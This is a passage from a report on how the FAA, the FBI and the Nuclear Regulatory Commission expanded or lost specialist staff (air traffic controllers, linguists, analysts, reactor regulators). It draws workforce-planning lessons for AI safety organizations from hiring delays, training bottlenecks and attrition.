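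The medical check loses many candidates partly because it can take so long. Those whose answers to a psychological questionnaire raise concerns need a further evaluation, which has taken more than two years on average. In August 2024, about 1,200 of the 2,600 candidates in the pipeline were waiting for one. The FAA began paying the assessors closer to market rates and added staff, and by June 2025 about 1,000 of 4,600 candidates were waiting. Losses from administrative delays like this are probably the easiest to reduce, since reducing them doesn't require anyone to become better at air traffic control.

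Training at the academy in Oklahoma City begins with a 19-day course in the basics. Students then spend 37 to 66 days learning to work either at an airport or at an en route centre, where controllers use radar to direct aircraft cruising between airports. They need 70% to pass. The National Academies found that the academy's failure rate rose from 7% in 2010 to 41% in 2017 and was 26% in 2024. The rate was generally higher when classes were larger.

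Graduates go to one of the FAA's 313 facilities, where they study the local airspace, practise on simulators and then direct real aircraft while a certified controller supervises. They qualify on one position at a time and become fully certified once they can work them all. This takes about two years at smaller facilities. At en route centres the average rose from 3.1 years in 2010 to 4.3 in 2019, the last year for which nearly all trainees' results are known.

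A controller's certification applies to only one facility. The busiest airports mostly take controllers who have already certified somewhere quieter, and they need about another year and a half to requalify. This route takes about five years from the start of training. Nuclear regulators also have to train new inspectors at length before letting them work alone.

Better selection would help, but the current test is a limited predictor of success. Among people who received offers, 33% of those with perfect scores had certified or were still training, compared with 26% of those who scored between 85 and 90. The gap was larger between those who had attended a college course in air traffic control (41%) and those who had not (22%). Much of that gap arose before the academy, because the college students were far less likely to drop out during the medical and security checks. They may have been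 surer that they wanted the job.

### Why instructors limit the number of trainees

Almost all the academy's instructors are retired controllers, and many do not want to travel to Oklahoma City for part-time work. Retired controllers also teach in classrooms and on simulators at about 150 facilities. But they are no longer up to date with a facility's procedures, so only its own certified controllers can supervise a trainee who is directing real aircraft.

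In September 2025 the FAA's facilities had 10,693 certified controllers, 2,529 trainees and another 1,001 controllers requalifying after a move. That is about one person training or requalifying for every three certified controllers. The New York radar facility on Long Island had 61 trainees and 112 certified controllers, against a target of 160.

A short-staffed facility may also ask trainees to cover positions they have already mastered instead of learning new ones, which delays their certification. The National Academies did not find that facilities with few certified controllers generally took longer to train people, but thought this might be true of some of the largest facilities.

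AI safety fellowships also struggle to find mentors, but a research group can postpone a project for a few months while its senior staff teach. A control tower has to keep handling aircraft, and the FAA's main alternative is to reduce the number of flights, as it did in 1981.

Hiring people with experience, usually from the military, avoids much of the difficulty. About 81% of them certify, and at a busy airport they can do so in roughly two and a half years. But the FAA cannot decide how many controllers leave the armed forces. According to the GAO, their share of hires fell from 37% in 2019 to 20% in 2023.

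### What 2,200 trainees a year add

In 2025 the FAA hired 2,028 trainees and lost 1,460 people, including trainees who failed. The workforce grew by 568, but new trainees cannot replace certified controllers for several years.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned hires | 2,200 | 2,300 | 2,400 |
| Trainees who leave or fail | 951 | 972 | 1,000 |
| Certified controllers who leave | 760 | 782 | 842 |
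| Net gain in people | 489 | 547 | 557 |
| Net gain in certified controllers | 274 | 166 | 178 |

For 2026, the identity for qualified staff is:

*10,968 certified controllers = 10,694 a year earlier + 1,034 who qualify − 760 who leave*

The FAA does not publish the figure of 1,034, but it can be calculated from the other three numbers. It is approximate because certified controllers drop out of the count while they requalify at a new facility. The 760 who leave include people who are promoted or transferred to other jobs, as well as those who retire or resign.

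Over three years, 6,900 hires add only 618 certified controllers, or about one for every eleven. Most of the other hires fail, are still training in 2028, or replace people who leave.

Keeping certified controllers is therefore very valuable. If a tenth fewer left in 2026, the FAA would immediately have 76 more. To gain 76 through hiring, it would need about 150 extra trainees, assuming that half certify, and would have to wait years for them. That assumption is cautious. The National Academies reported two FAA estimates of how many of 1,800 hires would certify, one of about 1,250 and the other of about 900.

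### How many controllers are enough?

The FAA's target for 2026 is 12,563 controllers. Whether it has enough depends on who counts towards that number.

| Controllers counted, September 2025 | Number | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully certified at their current facility | 10,693 | 1,870 short |
| Also those requalifying after a move | 11,694 | 869 short |
| Also trainees at facilities | 14,223 | 1,660 over |

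Even the headcount is uncertain, since the GAO's total for facilities at about the same date, including trainees, is 13,164.

The staffing target has also changed. The FAA multiplies the number of controllers it needs on duty by a factor that allows for leave, training and other duties, and it recently cut this factor from 2.14 to 1.87. That change alone would reduce the target by about an eighth without any hiring. The controllers' union, NATCA (2025), put the shortage at about 3,800 controllers and blamed it on the FAA's staffing model. The union prefers a model it developed jointly with the FAA, which starts from a survey of facility managers.

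The National Academies committee preferred the FAA's traditional model, mainly because it can forecast needs as traffic changes. It thought the joint model probably overestimated the time controllers need for other duties. But the traditional model's estimates of how long tasks take were at least a decade old, and the committee had no records of close calls to test either model against. The committee's best argument against NATCA is that the FAA had failed to hire even the traditional model's lower number of controllers, and a higher target would not have reopened the academy in 2020.

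Pay does little to settle the dispute, because the government employs most of the country's civilian controllers and sets their pay. Overtime, which is more informative, rose from 1.7% of hours in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, when it cost $259 million. However, the National Academies found heavy overtime even at facilities that met their staffing targets, which suggests that poor scheduling may be partly responsible.

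The FAA goes further. Controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, and it calculates that raising this to five would provide enough capacity to meet its targets. That looks optimistic, since its own figures show no year since 2008 in which the average reached five hours. The National Academies had time for only a limited analysis of scheduling. In September 2026 the FAA was nevertheless withholding part of a pay rise that Congress had approved until it made better use of existing staff, according to Wagner (2026), in *Air traffic controllers are still waiting on 2.8% of their congressionally approved…*

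Estimates of how many researchers AI safety needs must be much less certain than estimates of how many controllers the FAA needs. The FAA can count flights and time tasks, yet it and its own controllers still disagree by more than a couple of thousand people about the number required.

### Controllers in the wrong places

A national total can hide severe local shortages. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that 20 of 26 critical facilities had less than 85% of the staff they needed. The New York radar facility had 54% and Miami's tower had 66%, according to AVweb's *DOT Audit Critiques FAA’s Response To Shortage Of Air Traffic Controllers*.

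Meanwhile, about 30% of all facilities were more than 10% above their staffing targets, though none of these were en route centres. According to the National Academies, the airport facilities more than 15% above target had the equivalent of about 1,700 full-time controllers in total. Only some of them could leave before their own facilities fell short, but they could requalify elsewhere much faster than a beginner could train. However, transfers are almost always voluntary, and only about a fifth of controllers leaving overstaffed facilities went to understaffed ones.

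In 2024, after years of failing to staff the Long Island facility, the FAA tried a more forceful approach. It moved responsibility for the airspace around Newark airport to Philadelphia and offered some controllers as much as $100,000 to relocate. The inspector general found that seven people volunteered, the FAA sent compulsory transfer notices to 17 others, and 12 eventually moved. By October 2025, six of them had retired or left Philadelphia (Brodsky, 2026, *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers*).

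Buildings and equipment for the project cost nearly $40 million, and the inspector general expected staff costs to exceed $30 million. The FAA was able to move the work but could not make experienced people stay at the new location. Philadelphia is still almost 50% below its staffing target, so the FAA limits flights at Newark, and Long Island is also still short of staff.

### Faster hiring and higher pay since 2024

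The FAA has since cut its hiring process from eight steps to five, saving more than four months in some cases. It raised starting pay at the academy by nearly 30% and added bonuses for finishing. The academy also has 15% more instructors, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

The FAA hired a record 2,235 trainees in 2026, and more than 1,300 graduated from the academy (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*). The number of certified controllers reached its highest level in a decade (Baehr, 2026, *FAA breaks controller hiring record after chief warned system was ‘chronically understaffed’*). Most people hired since 2025 cannot have certified yet, so that increase mainly reflects earlier hiring and better retention.

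The GAO criticized the FAA for setting a target for the number of hires but not for how many trainees should certify or how long certification should take. AI safety programmes could make the same mistake by counting fellows without tracking what they do afterwards.

Some colleges can now teach the academy's course themselves, so their graduates go straight to a facility. The FAA had approved 11 such programmes at 10 schools by the end of September 2025. The National Academies expected only about 25 hires a year from them at first, partly because the FAA does not fund the colleges. These graduates free up places at the academy, but they still need certified controllers to supervise them. Simulators may do more to reduce the demand on those controllers, since the FAA reports that they shorten training by 27%.

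The evidence for retention bonuses is mixed. Nearly 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired received them in 2025, at a cost of $12.3 million, or about $31,000 each. The FAA credits the bonuses with keeping all of them, but only 24% of controllers retire in the first year they can, so many would probably have stayed anyway. Retirements that year were slightly higher than the FAA had projected. If a quarter of the recipients would otherwise have left, the FAA paid about $123,000 for each person the bonuses kept that year, which may still be good value when a replacement takes years to train.

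### The 2025 shutdown

The federal government shut down again on 1 October 2025, this time for 43 days. The FAA was better prepared than in 2018–19. It kept hiring, facilities continued to train people, and the academy stayed open on money left from earlier years. But controllers had to work without pay until the shutdown ended, and rising absences contributed to delays and cancelled flights.

Some candidates turned down jobs and some trainees left because they did not know what would happen next. The Washington Examiner's *Shutdown wiped out hundreds of FAA controller trainees, compounding staffing woes* put the losses in the hundreds. If 300 trainees left and half of them would have certified, the FAA lost about 150 future controllers to the shutdown, nearly as many as it expects to add in all of 2027.

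## Intelligence analysts and linguists after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates terrorism inside the United States, recruited linguists who could already translate. They waited more than a year on average before starting work while the FBI tested and vetted them, whereas air traffic controllers spend years in training after the FAA hires them.

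By March 2005 the FBI had one and a half times as many linguists as on the day of the attacks. By September 2006 it had doubled its number of intelligence analysts, who piece together information from different sources. It still missed its hiring targets for both and gave many of its new analysts surprisingly little analysis to do.

### What the agencies lacked in 2001

In *Foreign Languages* (2002), GAO reported how many translator and interpreter posts stood empty in fiscal year 2001. (Most years in this section are fiscal years.)

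| Employer | Authorized posts | Filled | Vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army (five critical languages) | 329 | 183 | 44% |
| State Department | 50 | 37 | 26% |
| FBI | 415 | 360 | 13% |

The vacancies overstate the shortage, because all three employers also used contractors. The State Department could call on more than 1,800 of them. But counting speakers doesn't measure how well they speak. The government grades proficiency from 0 to 5, and translators generally need at least level 3. The Defense Department expected to spend more than a year bringing a beginner in Arabic to level 2, and reaching level 3 usually took practical experience as well. According to government research, a level 3 speaker is up to four times as productive as one at level 2.

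The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found that FBI managers had often used qualified analysts to answer phones, according to *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Hire, Train, and Retain Intelligence Analysts* (2005), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The Commission also found that the FBI had given its counterterrorism agents too few translators, which left a significant backlog of untranslated intercepts.

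Money was part of the problem. Former FBI director Louis Freeh told the 9/11 Commission that before the attacks the FBI had asked to hire almost 1,900 counterterrorism linguists, analysts and agents and was allowed 76, according to the security news site OODA Loop.

### Twenty thousand applications

On 17 September 2001 the FBI's director announced a critical need for contract linguists in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Mandarin. More than 20,000 people applied within 30 days, according to *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program*, a 2004 report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

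Each applicant the FBI selected had to pass a language test, a security interview, a polygraph and a background investigation, and then receive a Top Secret clearance. The table totals three years of figures from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005).

| Contract linguist applicants, 2002–2004 | Number |
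|---|---|
| Selected for processing | 9,878 |
| Failed the language test | 3,305 |
| Failed the polygraph | 398 |
| Rejected as unsuitable | 197 |
| Denied access by the Security Division | 79 |
| Hired | 748 |

About five times as many applicants failed the language test as failed the security checks. The remaining applicants, about half of the total, had presumably given up or were still waiting. So security screening mostly slowed the FBI's hiring, although some good candidates surely took other jobs while they waited.

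Before 2002, the FBI took about two years to hire a contract linguist. The average fell to 13 months by early 2004, then rose to 16 a year later. The FBI put the later figure at 14 because it counted only the time applicants spent in the four main stages. *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Fine, 2010), the inspector general's testimony to Congress, gives an average of 19 months for 2005 to 2008. The clearance review could take up to 14 months and language testing another five, according to *FBI's lack of translators*, a news report on the Transpanish site.

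Consultants whom the FBI hired in 2004 found that applications spent more than 70% of the processing time waiting in a queue, and they had not looked at the final clearance decision. When the FBI urgently needed a particular language, it could hire people in an average of 31 days without skipping any checks, by flying applicants in for their tests and giving investigators strict deadlines. The head of the language section said the FBI had done this by stopping everything else, so it could not work that way all the time. Moving a few applicants to the front of a queue also makes everyone else wait longer.

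The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 was supposed to speed up clearances across the government, partly by putting one body in charge of all the investigations. The FBI was still conducting its own in 2007. Its average time to hire an analyst rose from 132 days in 2004 to 217 in 2006, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-Up Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Hire, Train…* (2007). FBI officials mainly blamed the number of candidates who needed background checks at the same time.

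This record supports the Institute for Law & AI's proposal to give security clearances to a reserve of AI specialists before a crisis. If most of the delay in getting a clearance is waiting, specialists can go through it before they are needed.

### Growth through contractors

Nearly all the growth in the FBI's linguist workforce between September 2001 and March 2005 came from contractors. The bureau added 439 contract linguists and 16 staff linguists.

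| Year | Hiring target | Hired | Staff linguists | Contract linguists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | – | – | 391 | 492 | 883 |
| 2002 | 297–352 | 254 | 404 | 657 | 1,061 |
| 2003 | 263 | 164 | 416 | 779 | 1,195 |
| 2004 | 332 | 205 | 406 | 860 | 1,266 |
| 2005, to March | 264 (whole year) | 147 | 407 | 931 | 1,338 |

The figures for targets and hires cover only the languages for which the FBI set targets, and those targets were only for funded posts. The FBI also estimated its workforce gap by calculating how many linguists its workload required. By March 2005 it had enough linguists in 23 of 52 languages, but in only four of the 14 "higher density" ones, which had high demand, high supply or both.

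Contractors do not seem to have cost more per hour than staff linguists. In 2001 the FBI paid $15 million to 463 contract linguists who averaged 16 hours a week, or about $39 an hour. Salaries and benefits for its 391 staff linguists came to $30.7 million, or about $38 an hour before allowing for holidays. The FBI probably used contractors mainly for flexibility, since the funding was unpredictable. In 2004 more than half of the language programme's budget of nearly $70 million came from a supplementary appropriation, most of which would not recur.

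But contractors had no obligation to be available. Those working on counterterrorism and counterintelligence (work against foreign spies) averaged 29 hours a week in 2004, and FBI officials said gaps in their availability could disrupt investigations. Many linguists also left. The FBI hired 626 between the attacks and April 2004, 548 of them contractors, but its total rose by only 331. By September 2008 the total had fallen to 1,298.

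### Why the recordings kept piling up

Even with more linguists, the FBI could not review all the audio it collected. The first two rows come from the inspector general and the last from the website Privacy SOS, which summarized the 2009 audit.

| Period | Hours of audio collected | Hours not reviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 – December 2003 | 1.68 million | 479,000 | 29% |
| October 2001 – March 2005 | 2.59 million | 708,000 | 27% |
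| 2006–2008 | 4.8 million | 1.2 million | 25% |

Linguists were reviewing much more than before, but the FBI was also recording much more. For planning, it assumed that a full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio a year. The backlog grew by 229,000 hours in the 15 months to March 2005, so the FBI would have needed roughly 180 more full-time linguists just to stop the backlog growing.

It is unclear whether the FBI needed them. Some recordings were noise or duplicates, and the FBI never intended to translate much of the counterintelligence audio unless a later lead pointed to it. Its policy was to review all counterterrorism audio. The raw backlog of that audio in 2008 was nearly 47,000 hours, but the FBI's corrected figure was 4,770. Fine thought the true figure was between the two. The Department of Justice (2010) replied that the FBI was reviewing more than 99% of its counterterrorism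 audio.

Even a small backlog can matter if it includes recordings from high-priority cases. In March 2005, none of the counterterrorism backlog came from the highest-priority cases, but 72% came from the second-highest priority category.

Reducing the work sometimes helped more than hiring. In April 2004, contractors at the FBI's Washington office filtered out almost 30,000 unintelligible calls totaling more than 1,800 hours. Doing that every month would save the work of about 22 full-time linguists. AI safety organizations could similarly decide which tests are worth running before they estimate how many evaluators they need.

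### New analysts on trash duty

| Year | Analysts hired | Change in the total | Total at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 46 | – | 1,023 |
| 2002 | 98 | −11 | 1,012 |
| 2003 | 265 | +168 | 1,180 |
| 2004 | 349 | +233 | 1,413 |
| 2005 | 678 | +585 | 1,998 |
| 2006 | 375 | +176 | 2,174 |

These figures include people who transferred from other FBI jobs. The starting number is uncertain because the same audit also lists fewer than 200 analysts before the attacks, presumably using a narrower definition.

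In 2002 the FBI lost more analysts than it hired. Hiring then accelerated, but 32% of funded analyst posts were vacant at the end of 2004. A recruitment drive in early 2005 attracted over 11,000 applicants, yet 16% of posts were still vacant at the end of 2006. The FBI had used the number of funded posts as its hiring target without working out how many analysts it needed. In 2007 officials expected to take another three to five years to develop a method for doing so.

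The FBI was also not making full use of the analysts it had. In the 2005 audit, analysts told the inspector general that they spent 31% of their time on administrative work, a third of it unrelated to their jobs. They escorted visitors around the building, collected official trash for burning, and answered phones and radios. In the field offices, 39% of analysts had not worked on any intelligence product for distribution in the previous three months.

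Special agents, the FBI's investigators, supervised most of the analysts, and 27% of analysts said agents rarely or never understood what analysts could do. The analysts the FBI had worked hardest to attract, including those with advanced degrees or military intelligence experience, were the least satisfied with their assignments. Analysts who planned to leave most often cited retirement, followed by reasons such as pay, promotion, the work itself and a lack of respect for the position. Of the analysts hired since 2002, 35% did not expect to stay five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Exodus of Staff Hobbles the FBI* reported that some analysts went to other intelligence agencies such as the CIA.

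Yet analyst attrition never rose above 10% a year between 2002 and 2006. Congress let the FBI offer analysts higher grades and retention bonuses from December 2004. By 2007, the inspector general found that managers had largely stopped giving analysts work unrelated to analysis, but the divide between analysts and agents remained. An AI company could easily have the same trouble if it hires safety researchers faster than its engineers learn what to ask of them.

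### A workforce with little experience

By September 2006, between 46% and 64% of the FBI's analysts had been in the job for less than three years. The exact share depends on whether the analysts who left were mostly new or mostly experienced.

The FBI had trouble training so many newcomers. It opened a five-week basic course in 2002, but only 264 analysts had attended by April 2004, and over 60% of those asked said it had not met their expectations. A seven-week course replaced it, then a nine-week one that FBI officials admitted was much the same. In 2006, 55% of the 60 analysts the inspector general interviewed said their training had not prepared them for tasks such as writing intelligence assessments. Supervisors spent a lot of time correcting drafts, which suggests that the new analysts were also taking up experienced analysts' time.

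The recruits seem to have been good. Many supervisors said that new analysts were better educated and more creative than earlier ones. The audits do not show whether the FBI's analysis became more accurate, because the auditors relied on interviews, surveys and counts of reports and did not compare the analysts' judgements with what later happened.

The FBI had a more direct way to check linguists' work. Its policy required an experienced colleague to review everything a new linguist translated in the first three months. None of the four offices that the inspector general examined had managed this, because the reviewers were also overworked translators. The offices had reviewed 151 of the 258 linguists with more than a year's service and found the work of 17 unsatisfactory, about one in nine of those reviewed. The new linguists, whose work most needed checking, might well have done worse.

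### Scholarships and reserves

The government also had slower ways to find linguists. Under the National Security Education Program, students received scholarships for advanced language study and agreed to work for a national security agency afterwards. The government offers cybersecurity students the same kind of arrangement. In 2001 the programme committed about $3 million to 215 scholarships, or about $14,000 each. These students had to meet the needs of every agency in every language, while the FBI alone hired 254 linguists the following year. Many of the students would also have needed years of practice before they could pass the FBI's language test.

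The Army trained its own linguists, and a year of Chinese or Korean cost about $27,000. More than 45% of the linguists who intercepted communications left after their first tour, which lasted four to six years and could include two years of training. The Army had started sending recruiters to look for native speakers instead, which was cheaper.

The Army could call on several hundred linguists in a Utah National Guard brigade for temporary help. The FBI could in theory draw on over 1,000 of its agents and analysts who spoke a foreign language well enough to work in it, but few of them were ever free to translate because they already had other full-time jobs.

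### Machine translation

In 2002 language experts told GAO that software would never replace a human translator's grasp of nuance, slang and cultural references. Machine translation is far better now, and much of the FBI's backlog did not require a perfect translation, because the FBI needed to find the few recordings worth a linguist's time. By 2010 it was using automated tools to decide which electronic files to review.

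Better software probably reduces the need for people to listen to everything, but it is less able to replace the most skilled linguists. They have to recognize when two suspects are talking in code, and they could spend months on a single prosecution, producing exact translations and testifying in court. In 2015 a commission that reviewed the FBI's progress since the attacks still wanted the bureau to hire more linguists and raise the status of its analysts, according to The New York Times' *Report Credits F.B.I. With Progress Since 9/11…*.

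The FBI had about 38,000 employees in total in April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025). If it cuts linguists because software can process more of the audio, it should be fairly sure that the software works, because hiring a replacement would take 19 months at the pace of 2005 to 2008.

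## Nuclear regulators since 2005: staffing up, cutting back and losing experts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American civilian reactors, tried to hire before its workload grew, whereas the FBI hired most of its new linguists and analysts after its own had jumped. After 2005, electric companies announced plans for about 30 reactors, and the NRC expanded to review them. Nearly all the expected applications came in, but companies have finished only two of the reactors. The agency then shrank for years. In 2025 and early 2026 it lost hundreds of experienced people while interest in new reactors was growing again.

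### Preparing for 20 applications

The NRC had received no application to build a power reactor since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 offered financial incentives for new reactors. By September 2007, companies had told the agency to expect 20 applications for 31 reactors, 14 of them within the next fiscal year. (Most years in this section are fiscal years.) The industry had already spent more than $2 billion preparing these plans, according to GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (2007).

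The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 3,100 employees in early 2006 and wanted nearly 4,000 by 2010. Over the same period, the share of staff eligible to retire was expected to rise from 16% to 33%. The agency would have to hire 300 to 400 people a year to grow and replace those who left, according to GAO's *Human Capital* (2007). It also created an Office of New Reactors, which had about 350 staff by August 2007 and planned to have 500 in 2008.

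The NRC estimated how many people it needed by listing the tasks in earlier licence reviews and the skills each task required. Project management, civil engineering, instrumentation, law and the licensing of reactor operators made up more than half the effort. It expected each review to take 42 months, with 30 for the staff's work and 12 for a public hearing.

These estimates were uncertain because nobody had yet used the new licensing process. The NRC assumed that the safety review would take half as much staff time if an application closely matched an earlier one for the same design. But many of the matching applications were due at almost the same time as the ones they copied, and some would arrive before the agency had approved the design. The NRC had already underestimated the work on three simpler permits, which only settled whether a site was suitable.

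### Recruiting people and keeping their knowledge

In 2006 the NRC hired 371 people, beating its original target of 300. About half of them replaced people who had left. More than half were mid-career recruits, many from the nuclear industry. Converting these experienced workers into regulators saved some training, but most new employees still needed one to several years of courses and experience to do the job fully.

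The NRC would have struggled to fill its vacancies with graduates alone. American universities awarded fewer than 700 degrees a year in nuclear engineering and health physics (radiation protection) combined, and only about 60% of new nuclear engineering graduates went straight into civilian jobs in the United States. The NRC also generally required US citizenship, which ruled out 47% of the people earning doctorates in nuclear engineering. It planned to spend nearly $5 million on university programmes in 2007, but students may graduate after demand has fallen, as happened in the physics boom after Sputnik.

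GAO examined four other ways in which the NRC was trying to build its workforce:

- **Recruitment bonuses.** Over 140 recruits received a total of $979,000 in 2006, or about $7,000 each. Only six had received one in 2004.
- **Early replacement.** The NRC could hire someone's successor up to a year before that person left, so that the two could work together. In 2006 it did this for 12 posts, at a cost of about $565,000.
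- **Rehired retirees.** Congress let the agency pay retirees a full salary on top of their pensions when a post was hard to fill. It employed 46 of them in 2006 for about $2.3 million.
- **A skills database.** Employees recorded what they could do, how well they could do it and when they could retire. Managers recorded the skills they expected to need, and the agency looked for gaps.

In 2006 the NRC closed about 55 gaps in critical skills, identified 115 new ones and still had 76 left from earlier years. Planning for new reactors would naturally reveal new needs, so the increase does not necessarily mean the agency was falling behind.

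GAO concluded that the NRC had so far recruited and retained people well, but the NRC counted the incentives it paid without checking whether they had changed anyone's decision to join or stay. One manager also thought the NRC put too much effort into recruiting beginners, who were plentiful, and too little into recruiting people with industry experience. AI safety organizations likewise have many beginners among their applicants and few experienced people.

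A lack of space was also limiting the expansion, and a budget shortfall threatened to limit it further. The NRC had filled its headquarters in Maryland, and some training classes started six months late because it had to find rooms for them. By January 2007, congressional leaders had announced that they intended to hold most agencies' budgets at the previous year's level, which would give the NRC $95 million less than it had expected. The NRC warned that it might then have to stop almost all hiring, less than a year before the first applications were due.

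### Eighteen applications and two reactors

Companies eventually submitted 18 applications for 28 reactors, so the NRC's forecast of applications was quite accurate. But they finished only two of the reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. The owners of two more in South Carolina abandoned them half-built in 2017.

Much of the interest in 2007 had depended on expensive natural gas and the possibility that Congress would limit carbon emissions from coal. Gas then became cheap, Congress set no limit, and many companies suspended or withdrew their applications. The NRC still had reviews to do, so much of its expansion was useful. After those reviews it had much less work, because companies had started building at only two of the sites.

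From 2014 the NRC cut posts under its Project Aim programme. By 2018 its budget paid for about 3,190 full-time posts, based on the comparison in its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. Some people were already warning in 2017 that it might cut staff shortly before it needed them again.

The danger was real, but keeping everyone would have been expensive. If the NRC had kept 500 surplus employees from 2017 to 2025, at an assumed $200,000 each a year including all costs, it would have spent $800 million, not much less than its whole annual budget. Many of those people would have retired or left anyway. Keeping only some of them, in the specialties that took longest to learn, would have been easier to justify.

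### 510 departures and 59 arrivals

The NRC's workforce was growing again by 2023. The agency projected the 2026 figures from past averages and departures up to late December 2025.

| Year | Left | Joined | Net change | Attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 189 | 107 | −82 | 6.8% |
| 2021 | 181 | 133 | −48 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 253 | 209 | −44 | 9.4% |
| 2023 | 198 | 280 | +82 | 7.4% |
| 2024 | 211 | 279 | +68 | 7.6% |
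| 2025 | 335 | 105 | −230 | 12.4% |
| 2026 (projected) | 346 | 186 | −160 | 12.0% |

In 2023 and 2024 the NRC hired 559 people to gain 150. It lost all of that gain and more in 2025.

Officials gave more recent figures at a public meeting with the commissioners in May 2026. According to NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), 510 permanent employees left between 1 January 2025 and 19 April 2026, while 59 joined. About two-thirds of those who left retired, compared with 53% in the 2025 fiscal year. Many of those leaving were senior managers or specialists with decades of experience.

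Government policy explains much of this. About 112 people left through the deferred resignation programme, which let federal employees agree to leave on a later date. A hiring freeze also applied to all but critical posts until January 2026, so the 59 arrivals are a poor measure of how many people wanted to work there.

A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to reorganize, reduce its staff and set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions. The order said some functions, including new reactor licensing, might need to grow, according to *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Meanwhile, the agency expected many more applications for advanced reactors and was working on the possible restart of three closed plants, including one at Three Mile Island.

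In its budget request for 2027, the NRC nevertheless asks for 2,606 posts, 196 fewer than in 2026. Most of the cuts are in the oversight of existing reactors, but posts for new reactors also fall slightly, from 317 to 306. The NRC expects simpler procedures to save work, and if they do, a smaller agency may be enough. But people left because they could retire or had a better offer, so the jobs they left are unlikely to be the ones that simpler procedures make unnecessary.

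### Good retention, slow hiring

The NRC's inspector general found that the agency retained staff well but hired slowly. Turnover was 7.4%, near the bottom of the usual federal range of 7 to 9%, according to FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report*. But the agency took an average of 148 days from identifying a post to making an offer, ranking 23rd out of 24 mid-sized agencies. A third of its employees were already eligible to retire.

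Low turnover was less reassuring than it looked, because many experienced people were staying by choice and could decide to leave at almost any time. The inspector general listed telework and flexible hours among the reasons for good retention. The NRC has since called employees back to the office, and people most often mention telework, stress and pay in its exit surveys.

Hiring does seem to have become faster. In May 2026 officials reported an average of 53 days for outside recruits, not counting background checks. The whole process, up to the day a recruit starts work, took about 100 days, compared with 130 before the freeze. But the NRC had hired so few people that it is unclear whether it can hire hundreds as quickly.

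The agency has also expanded its apprenticeship programme for science and engineering graduates. Apprentices train for three months and then spend five months in each of three parts of the agency. The first three groups produced 71 graduates. The NRC planned to take 30 apprentices in July 2026 and to recruit a new group every year. At that rate, it would take more than 11 years to recruit as many apprentices as the number of people who retired in those 16 months, and a new apprentice cannot immediately replace a senior inspector.

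The NRC gave supervisors guides for collecting information from departing staff, to keep more of their knowledge. Hiring replacements before staff left, as it did in 2006, would probably have worked better, but a hiring freeze makes it very difficult to employ two people in one post.

It is also paying more retention incentives, though some senior employees already earn close to the legal maximum. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed up nuclear licensing, gave it new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people but had not used the other two powers, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published that September. Officials said they first wanted to finish the reorganization and a new workforce-planning tool, which was already late.

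Waiting for the tool is hard to defend because the NRC could already name the specialists it was short of, including mechanical engineers and the resident inspectors who work at the plants. The agency has also been slow to find out which incentives work, which GAO recommended in 2007 and again later. As of July 2026, the NRC still had no measures of whether the ADVANCE Act powers helped.

### How worried the commissioners were

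At the May 2026 meeting, Commissioner Matthew Marzano called the fall in staff "untenable" if the NRC was to license reactors on time and oversee them properly. The workforce was at its smallest in well over a decade. Commissioner Bradley Crowell complained that the agency had discussed many of the same problems throughout his three and a half years there, without much change. He wanted workforce planning to determine which people the NRC needed, rather than just collect more data. The following week he gave senators the figures of 510 and 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026).

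Chairman Ho Nieh was more optimistic. He praised what the agency had achieved despite the departures, said it still had a very strong workforce, and asked mainly about training and succession planning for the remaining staff.

The disagreement partly depends on what happens to attrition. Jennifer Golder, the chief human capital officer, told Commissioner Douglas Weaver that she expected it to return to 7 or 8% from 2027, close to the 20-year average. That is plausible, because the deferred resignation programme is over. But in its budget request, the NRC expects attrition to stay high as private companies compete for its staff. The agency says it recruits well at entry level but struggles to keep people as their experience becomes more valuable elsewhere. If that is right, successful training will make some employees harder to keep.

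### The clean-up office: up to ten years to qualify

The Department of Energy's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up the waste left by nuclear weapons production, lost an even larger share of its staff than the NRC. Its federal workforce fell from 1,272 in 2023 to 856 at the end of 2025, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). In 2025, 409 people left, 312 of them through the deferred resignation programme. Fourteen nuclear engineers left that year, and 19 remained.

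GAO's 45% vacancy rate is really a workforce gap, measured against the 1,515 employees the office had said it needed in 2023. The office has since proposed a workforce of 950, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026). Against that target, it was only 94 people short, or about 10%. The lower target did not reduce the amount of nuclear waste, and in March 2026 officials said they had no plans to adjust the amount of work to match changes in staffing. GAO had reported in 2024 that understaffing and poor workforce management had contributed to delays, cost overruns and accidents.

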